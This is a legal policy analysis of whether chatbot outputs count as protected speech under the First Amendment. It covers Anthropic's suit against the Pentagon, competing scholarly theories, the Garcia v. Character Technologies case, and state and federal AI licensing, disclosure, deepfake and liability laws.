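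After Anthropic sued the Pentagon, Cato joined FIRE, EFF and two other groups in an amicus brief, a legal argument filed by someone who is not a party to the case. Berry, Bennett and colleagues (2026) summarize the brief in *Anthropic v. Department of War*, on Cato's website. They argue that Claude works only because people at Anthropic give it "a set of editorial directions," so its responses resemble traditional media that human editors curate. They say the Pentagon retaliated against speech by punishing Anthropic for refusing to change its algorithm.

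The groups developed the argument in June in FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), which cites *Moody*. The brief treats Claude's safeguards as Anthropic's point of view in technical form. It claims that the demand that Anthropic change what Claude can be made to say, analyze and refuse was one violation, and that punishing Anthropic for its public statements was another.

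The facts fit the second claim much better. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the usage policy for military work was "a purely contractual limit." Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see how the military used Claude. A bookseller who forbids a customer to plan burglaries with an atlas sets a condition of sale without editing the atlas. The government later said it feared Anthropic might secretly alter the model to reflect the company's moral judgments. That fear concerns the model's design, but the two sides had not been negotiating about design.

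Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had used two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results. In March, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks an action while the case is decided. She called the government's measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" in the order, which the LessWrong post *Anthropic vs. DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* reproduces in full. On August 27, she entered final judgment for Anthropic on its First Amendment claim.

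Lin found that Amodei's public argument and what he told Hegseth in person about the company's limits were protected speech. A Pentagon memo had justified the designation partly by citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press," and she treated such passages as direct evidence of the government's motive. She did not need to decide whether designing Claude was speech. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) acknowledged that she had left open whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are protected speech "in their own right."

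The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's First Amendment reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the designation harmed the company, but he saw no causal link between the advocacy and the designation. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still included it in a $200 million contract award in July 2025. Officials acted against the company only when it refused a contract term they considered essential. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she concluded that the statute didn't authorize the designation, so she didn't address the First Amendment question. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States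 Department of War*, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court on October 13, and the case was still open in mid-November.

The two courts therefore agree that Anthropic's public advocacy is speech but disagree about why the government acted. Neither ruled for Anthropic on the theory that model design is speech. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning is the less favorable to Cato's argument. The brief maintains that Anthropic's limits on Claude are protected expression, in which case punishing the company for keeping them would have been punishing speech. The majority instead treated the refusal as a failed business negotiation.

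### Salib's case for lighter review

Salib argues that AI outputs belong in one of the First Amendment's less protected categories. He reasons by elimination. Outputs aren't the user's or the developer's speech, for the reasons above, and they aren't the AI's protected speech, because an AI has no rights. They also aren't the speech of the company that owns the model. Corporations have speech rights so that people don't lose theirs by organizing as a corporation, so if no person is speaking, the company has no speech right in the output.

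That leaves courts two ways to classify an output. They could treat it as speech from a speaker without rights, in which case the Constitution protects only people's interest in hearing it. Or they could treat the AI as a tool that helps people produce their own speech, like a loudspeaker or a theater. Salib argues that in both cases the law burdens protected speech only indirectly, so courts should apply intermediate scrutiny or a more lenient standard.

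The difference matters for safety rules. A law against chatbots giving instructions for making VX, a nerve agent, might survive even strict scrutiny. But developers can't control outputs precisely, and a model trained to refuse one recipe may still give a similar one when someone words the request cleverly. Salib thinks an effective law would therefore also have to cover less dangerous products, such as tear gas and rat poison, and strict scrutiny might not allow that. The usual test for punishing incitement fits even worse because it requires intent to cause imminent lawless action, and a model can produce a dangerous output that no human intended.

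Salib defends the lighter tests by comparing two laws that might silence a punk band. A ban on punk rock applies everywhere and singles out a kind of expression. A noise ordinance lets the band play in the daytime, in another neighborhood or at lower volume. The comparison gives him less support than he needs, because a law listing what chatbots may not say singles out content, as the ban on punk does. Salib could answer that the same ideas would remain available in books and from other people. That answer is reasonable for content about tear gas but weak if the forbidden content is criticism of the governor. He does say that legislators' discretion would be significant "but not limitless."

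Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) go further in *Intentionally Unintentional*. They argue that speech requires an intention to communicate, and that a language model has none because it only predicts which words are likely to come next. They conclude that users have a weak First Amendment claim to receive outputs, or none, because a listener's right depends on there being speech to receive. They found no binding American case that protects speech made without a human's significant, intentional involvement. The closest case they cite is from 1983, when a federal appeals court declined to consider whether a talking cat named Blackie had a right to free speech.

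Atkinson and colleagues limit their claim to large general-purpose models. They allow that an output may be speech when the developer directs the model to produce that particular output, though a light filter wouldn't be enough. Their position still leaves much less protection than Salib's. If a state banned chatbots from discussing abortion, Salib would have a court weigh the listeners' interest, while Atkinson and colleagues might leave the court with no interest to weigh.

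### The listener

The best answer to both papers is Barthold's main argument, which rests on the right to receive ideas. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the post office hold back foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, who wanted his copy of the *Peking Review*, had sued, and the Court found that the law burdened his First Amendment rights. The case didn't depend on whether the publisher in China had any such rights. Under decisions like this one, Americans have a right to receive ideas from door-to-door preachers, foreign adversaries and advertisers, and Barthold asks why they shouldn't have the same right when the source is a language model.

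Lyons (2026) makes a similar case in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He calls the search for a human speaker a "misguided side quest." Courts protect corporate, anonymous and fictional speech, he writes, and ask only whether the expression communicates something. He gives the examples of a patient asking about a diagnosis, a tenant asking about her rights and a student working through a philosophical problem, who would all lose information they were looking for if the state cut off the answers.

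Barthold cites *Smith v. California* (1959) to answer the possible objection that people have a right only to what is available after the government has regulated the source. In that case, the Supreme Court threw out a bookseller's conviction for possessing an obscene book. If booksellers were liable even for books whose contents they didn't know, they would stock only books they had inspected, and the public would have less to read. The same would happen if a state made AI companies liable for every bad answer.

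But people wrote the books in Smith's shop, the *Peking Review*, and the anonymous pamphlets and novels in Lyons's examples. Courts haven't required a human author mostly because almost every text they have considered had one. In *Virginia Pharmacy* (1976), the drug-price case that both men cite, the Court also wrote that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker," which helps the other side. Salib and his critics were already arguing about whether a chatbot or its developer counts as a willing speaker.

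The strength of the right is also uncertain. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to admit. The Court recognized their interest in hearing him but upheld the refusal because officials had given a legitimate reason. Barthold calls the case "a wash" and leaves it off his list. A judge could distinguish it because courts already defer to the government on immigration. Even so, it shows that the government can override a listener's right with a fairly ordinary justification, which is close to what Salib proposes. *Lamont* supports stronger protection, at least when the government burdens material because of its ideas.

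For everyday questions and answers, the listener theory is still the most convincing of the three, because it doesn't require anyone to have planned the reply. But Cato also wants refusals protected, and the listener theory doesn't support that, because a user whose request is refused has no interest as a listener in keeping the refusal. If the government orders a company to make its model answer, as Cato says the Pentagon did, the company needs the editorial theory.

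### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A federal court in Florida was the first to face the question, in a lawsuit Megan Garcia brought against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a queen from *Game of Thrones*, and he took his own life after a conversation with it. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

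In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused. She let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she wrote that it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM," or large language model, are speech. At that stage, she was "not prepared" to hold that they are.

Conway's order did not decide whether chatbot output is protected speech, though people sometimes cite it as a ruling that it isn't. A motion to dismiss comes before either side has presented evidence, and the judge asks only whether the plaintiff could win if the facts in her complaint are true. Denying the motion let the suit go forward. The company could have raised the defense again with evidence about how it built the system and what its users got from it, and Conway could then have accepted it. The case settled first, so she never decided the question and no appeals court reviewed her order. Lyons accurately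 says the court "punted." Conway's order doesn't bind other courts, and a later judge could hold that chatbot output is speech without contradicting anything she decided.

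## What the argument would mean for AI rules

Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech, so legislators drafting an AI bill can't be sure which test a judge will apply to it. Licenses, mandatory labels, bans on certain outputs and lawsuits over injuries raise different constitutional problems, and Cato's argument works better against some than others.

### Licensing

The licensing plan that Inserra criticizes began as a short outline that Senator Richard Blumenthal's office released in September 2023. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley wanted an independent oversight body to register companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a developer would need programs for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting harmful incidents.

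Inserra objects that the plan "rejects innovation in favor of government control." He worries that it would limit speech indirectly, because a startup that can't afford the paperwork would never release its more permissive chatbot. He doesn't call the license a prior restraint, but his later comparison of developers to newspaper editors supports calling it one, because the government can't license newspapers.

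Supporters answer that some harms can't be undone. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* argues that risk management "cannot be optional" when no one can predict what new systems will do. Mark and Scher compare licensing to the rules for aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors, whose makers must show that their products are safe before anyone uses them.

Suppose Congress enacts the plan and a startup builds a chatbot about as capable as GPT-4. The oversight body tests it and refuses a license, and the startup sues. On Cato's premises, the chatbot is an edited product and the license is official permission to publish it. The level of scrutiny would then depend on why the chatbot failed. If it broke into a computer network during the test, the refusal is based on what the software does, and intermediate scrutiny probably applies. If it explained how to grow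 a dangerous virus, the refusal is based on the subject of its answers, and the government must pass strict scrutiny. If it gave answers about immigration that officials considered hateful, the government would almost certainly lose. The outline requires testing but doesn't say what the tests should look for.

Mark and Scher accept that a test for bioweapon instructions may be content-based, but they think it could survive a First Amendment challenge. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist organizations. The government didn't have to prove that an attack was imminent. The precedent supports their view, but it covered only speech coordinated with particular organizations, while a chatbot answers anyone who asks.

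The startup would also challenge the procedure. The encryption rules in *Bernstein* lacked safeguards such as clear standards and prompt court review. The senators' outline doesn't mention these safeguards, though a statute could add them. Mark and Scher write that a content-neutral scheme doesn't need them, which goes slightly too far. The 2002 case they cite, about permits for events in Chicago's parks, still required adequate standards and effective court review.

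If the critics are right, the startup probably loses. If weights aren't speech and outputs get only the lighter review that Salib proposes, requiring a license for a chatbot is much like requiring one for an airplane. The startup's best hope would be to show that officials had punished it for opinions in the model's outputs. Cato's premises don't defeat the whole plan either, because it also covers facial recognition, and software that matches a face to a name in a police database has little in common with protected speech such as a newspaper.

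No court has ruled on a general license for AI models, because Congress hasn't created one. In September 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a stricter bill, which would keep an advanced model off the market until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). That requirement is easier to attack as a prior restraint than a duty to register.

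In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a milder draft bill, under which the government would license the auditors who review large developers instead of licensing the models. A Cato Institute commentary on the draft says that "AI tools are speech" and warns that audits and heavy penalties could push developers to block lawful content. But its only recommendations are that Congress keep the obligations content-neutral and suppress nothing beyond "limited, enumerated catastrophic harms." A rule against explaining how to make a nerve agent would fit that exception. The commentary thus partly answers whether a legislature could require companies to block such content, a question Inserra left open in 2024.

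### Disclosure

In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, proposed requiring a notice on television and radio political ads that contain AI-generated content. Three Cato scholars opposed the proposal in *Comments of Jennifer Huddleston, David Inserra, and Emma Hopp*. They repeated Huddleston's warning that people ignore labels that appear everywhere. They also argued that the notice would use up airtime, so a campaign with little money would have to shorten its message or buy a longer ad. They objected that the requirement would apply to broadcasts but not to the same ad online, and that the notice might make viewers distrust honest ads as much as deceptive ones.

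The scholars predicted that the rule would fail in court because Congress had given authority over such disclaimers to a different agency, the Federal Election Commission. They didn't mention the First Amendment, but a campaign could also challenge the rule on that ground. The best defense of the notice is that it tells viewers something they can't see for themselves and removes nothing from the ad. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a milder test than strict scrutiny and upheld rules that make political advertisers say who paid for an ad. A court might treat an AI notice the same way. A campaign that had used AI only to remove a passing truck from a shot could reply that the notice makes a truthful ad look fake.

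The government has more freedom when it orders a business to describe what it sells. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe him no fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose those costs. Under the resulting *Zauderer* test, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe it in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, a required disclosure must be "purely factual and uncontroversial," reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and not unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most disclosure laws when they apply this test.

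*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the *Zauderer* test harder to rely on. California had required pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post notices about services that included state-funded abortions. The Supreme Court refused to apply the test, partly because abortion is controversial. Companies have since argued that scientific disputes also count as controversy. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a required warning about cell phone radiation, but courts later rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

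The first major test for AI came when xAI, Elon Musk's company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued over a California law, AB 2013. The law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. xAI argued that the law compelled speech and was meant to root out bias in AI models. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He found that the claim about bias rested on a supporter's testimony and that nothing in the law required developers to discuss bias. He also concluded that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers compare products.

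Bernal was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but he declined to use *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has applied it only to misleading advertising. He instead chose a form of intermediate scrutiny for commercial speech, which asks whether a law goes further than necessary, and said it was too early to answer that question. He added that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning. The appeal was still before the Ninth Circuit in November 2026.

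The same court's decision could affect California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. Two earlier Ninth Circuit rulings suggest that some parts of these laws are more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than others. In 2024 the court blocked a law that made social media companies report on how they handle hate speech and misinformation, but suggested that a state could require them to publish their existing policies. It also blocked a law that made online services assess the risk of children seeing harmful content, because companies would have had to give opinions on a contested subject.

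A duty to publish a safety framework that a company already uses resembles the first, permissible kind of disclosure. A duty to judge whether a new model could cause a catastrophe is closer to the reports that the court blocked. The states could answer that those reports concerned other people's speech, while a judgment about whether a model can help someone build a weapon concerns the product itself. That is a good distinction, but the glyphosate ruling shows that a dispute about a product's dangers can defeat a disclosure law. A company could cite Huddleston's article denying that AI is about to end the world as evidence that the danger is disputed.

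### Limits on outputs

Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination covered AI systems that make or substantially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans and education. It required developers and the businesses using these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unintended disparities (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The best argument for such a law is that people can seldom find out why a computer rejected their loan application.

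xAI sued in April 2026, and Inserra supported the suit with an argument about viewpoint discrimination. The law exempted efforts "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." He reads this as punishing outputs that support forms of discrimination the state dislikes while allowing outputs that support the forms it likes. He relies on two Supreme Court cases that Colorado lost. In *303 Creative* (2023), the Court held that the state couldn't use its antidiscrimination law to make a website designer create messages she disagreed with. In *Chiles* (2026), it ruled 8–1 that the state's ban on conversion therapy, as applied to a Christian counselor, suppressed speech because of its viewpoint.

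Inserra quotes only part of the exemption. As Cooper and colleagues note, it covered systems whose sole purpose was "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool" for those reasons. A company could use AI to advertise a job to more people, which is very different from being permitted to generate favored opinions. The Justice Department, which joined the suit, read the clause as permission to discriminate, but it based its argument on the guarantee of equal protection, not on free speech.

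Both precedents also involved people whose work was speech. A score that leads a bank to reject a loan is closer to the rejection itself, which antidiscrimination law has governed for decades. Inserra's argument would be stronger if Colorado had tried to control what a chatbot tells people who ask about affirmative action. He fears the law would have had this effect because developers would have blocked lawful answers to be safe. But the law's duty of care applied only to systems with a substantial role in decisions like the bank's.

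No court ruled on his argument before the legislature changed the law. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and on May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, so the original will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law relies on transparency, documentation and consumer rights, and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. EPIC, the privacy group, noted that the change might make some or all of xAI's claims moot. But LawFuel reported after the repeal that the suit was still technically active and that the pause covered the new law too.

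A federal court ruled more clearly in a Montana case. A political committee used synthetic media to add pride flags and preferred pronouns to photos of candidates and printed the results on flyers. Three candidates complained under the state's 2025 deepfake law, a state official opened an investigation, and the committee sued. On September 16, 2026, the court found that the law restricted speech based on its content and viewpoint, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The court accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but held that the law wasn't narrowly tailored. Its preliminary injunction protects only the committee and its treasurer, so Montana can still enforce the law against others.

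The flyers were the committee's own political speech, so the ruling supports Cato's position on political deepfakes but doesn't settle anything about chatbots. A state worried about last-minute fakes could still try a narrower law. FIRE points out that some state laws define deepfakes so broadly that they cover images made without AI.

Minnesota's "nudification" ban prohibits companies that provide the tools from letting users create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate body parts when the original photo doesn't. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each violation. xAI sued days before the law took effect on August 1, 2026, calling it an overbroad, content-based restriction. The Justice Department backed the company, as Constantin reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026).

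On September 4 Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. His main reason, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, was the company's delay of about three months after the law passed. He also found no irreparable harm. He called the constitutional issues "complex," according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026), and did not decide who was likely to win. The Montana court, by contrast, had treated a serious First Amendment question as enough to tip the irreparable harm factor toward the committee.

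Frank's ruling kept the law in force for only four weeks. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the ban on hold during xAI's appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is unclear which argument persuaded the judges. The order is still encouraging for xAI, because judges usually grant such a pause only if they think the appeal has a reasonable chance of succeeding.

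Minnesota has a better case on the merits than Montana had, because a fake nude injures a particular person and adds little to public debate. In 2020 the state's highest court upheld a law against sharing private sexual images without consent, even under strict scrutiny. Unlike that law, which punished people who shared the images, the new one punishes companies for what their users make. *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) describes it as a strict-liability law, meaning that a company can be liable without knowing about the image or being careless. xAI says its image tool has rigorous protections, but it could still owe a fine if a user got around them. The Supreme Court rejected this kind of liability for the bookseller in *Smith v. California*. Legislators could reduce the problem by punishing only companies that know their tools make such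 images or recklessly ignore the risk.

### Liability after harm

Cato's scholars would rather wait for harm and then apply ordinary law. This is compatible with their view that outputs are speech, because even newspapers, which have full First Amendment protection, pay damages for libel. The Constitution affects what the victim must prove. A senator must meet the same demanding standard as a candidate who sues over a deepfake, while a private person can usually win by proving carelessness. If a chatbot invents a theft conviction for a schoolteacher, she might show carelessness by proving that the developer ignored her complaints while the chatbot kept repeating the claim.

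Cases of physical injury are harder to decide. In 1991, the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia wasn't liable to two people who relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court reasoned that product liability law covers physical things, not the ideas in a book. It distinguished aviation charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use them much like instruments. A chatbot that answers a question about mushrooms resembles the encyclopedia, while software that sets the dose on an insulin pump is closer to a chart.

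AEI, the think tank that published Lyons's article, takes a broad view of the protection in such cases. In an article on AI liability, it argues that the claim in *Garcia* should have faced strict scrutiny because the alleged harm came entirely from the chatbot's words. It compares the case to *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), in which the Supreme Court threw out damages against a church that had picketed a soldier's funeral. But the Court relied heavily on the fact that the church was speaking about public issues in a public place, while a chatbot's conversation with a 14-year-old is private and not about public issues. A claim that the company should have checked its users' ages also doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. AEI's argument is stronger when a plaintiff objects to particular sentences the chatbot produced.

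Besides fraud law, Inserra points to the agencies that oversee drugs, cars, consumer products, aviation, securities and employment. Wharton's *The Colorado AI Act, xAI, and the DOJ* adds that discrimination, consumer protection and negligence law would still apply if courts struck down state AI laws. These laws rarely raise a speech problem when they target a decision. A lender that uses a model to reject applicants because of their race breaks the law whether or not the model's output is speech.

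Inserra is mostly thinking of liability for users, such as scammers. The Hawley–Blumenthal outline would also let victims sue the developer, and it would make clear that AI companies can't use Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Inserra lists developer liability among the plan's burdens. If the scammer is overseas or has no money, his victims may recover nothing unless ordinary negligence law applies to the company that made the tool. Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent against the disasters that worry Mark and Scher, because a company can lose no more than it owns, which would be far less than the damage from an epidemic.
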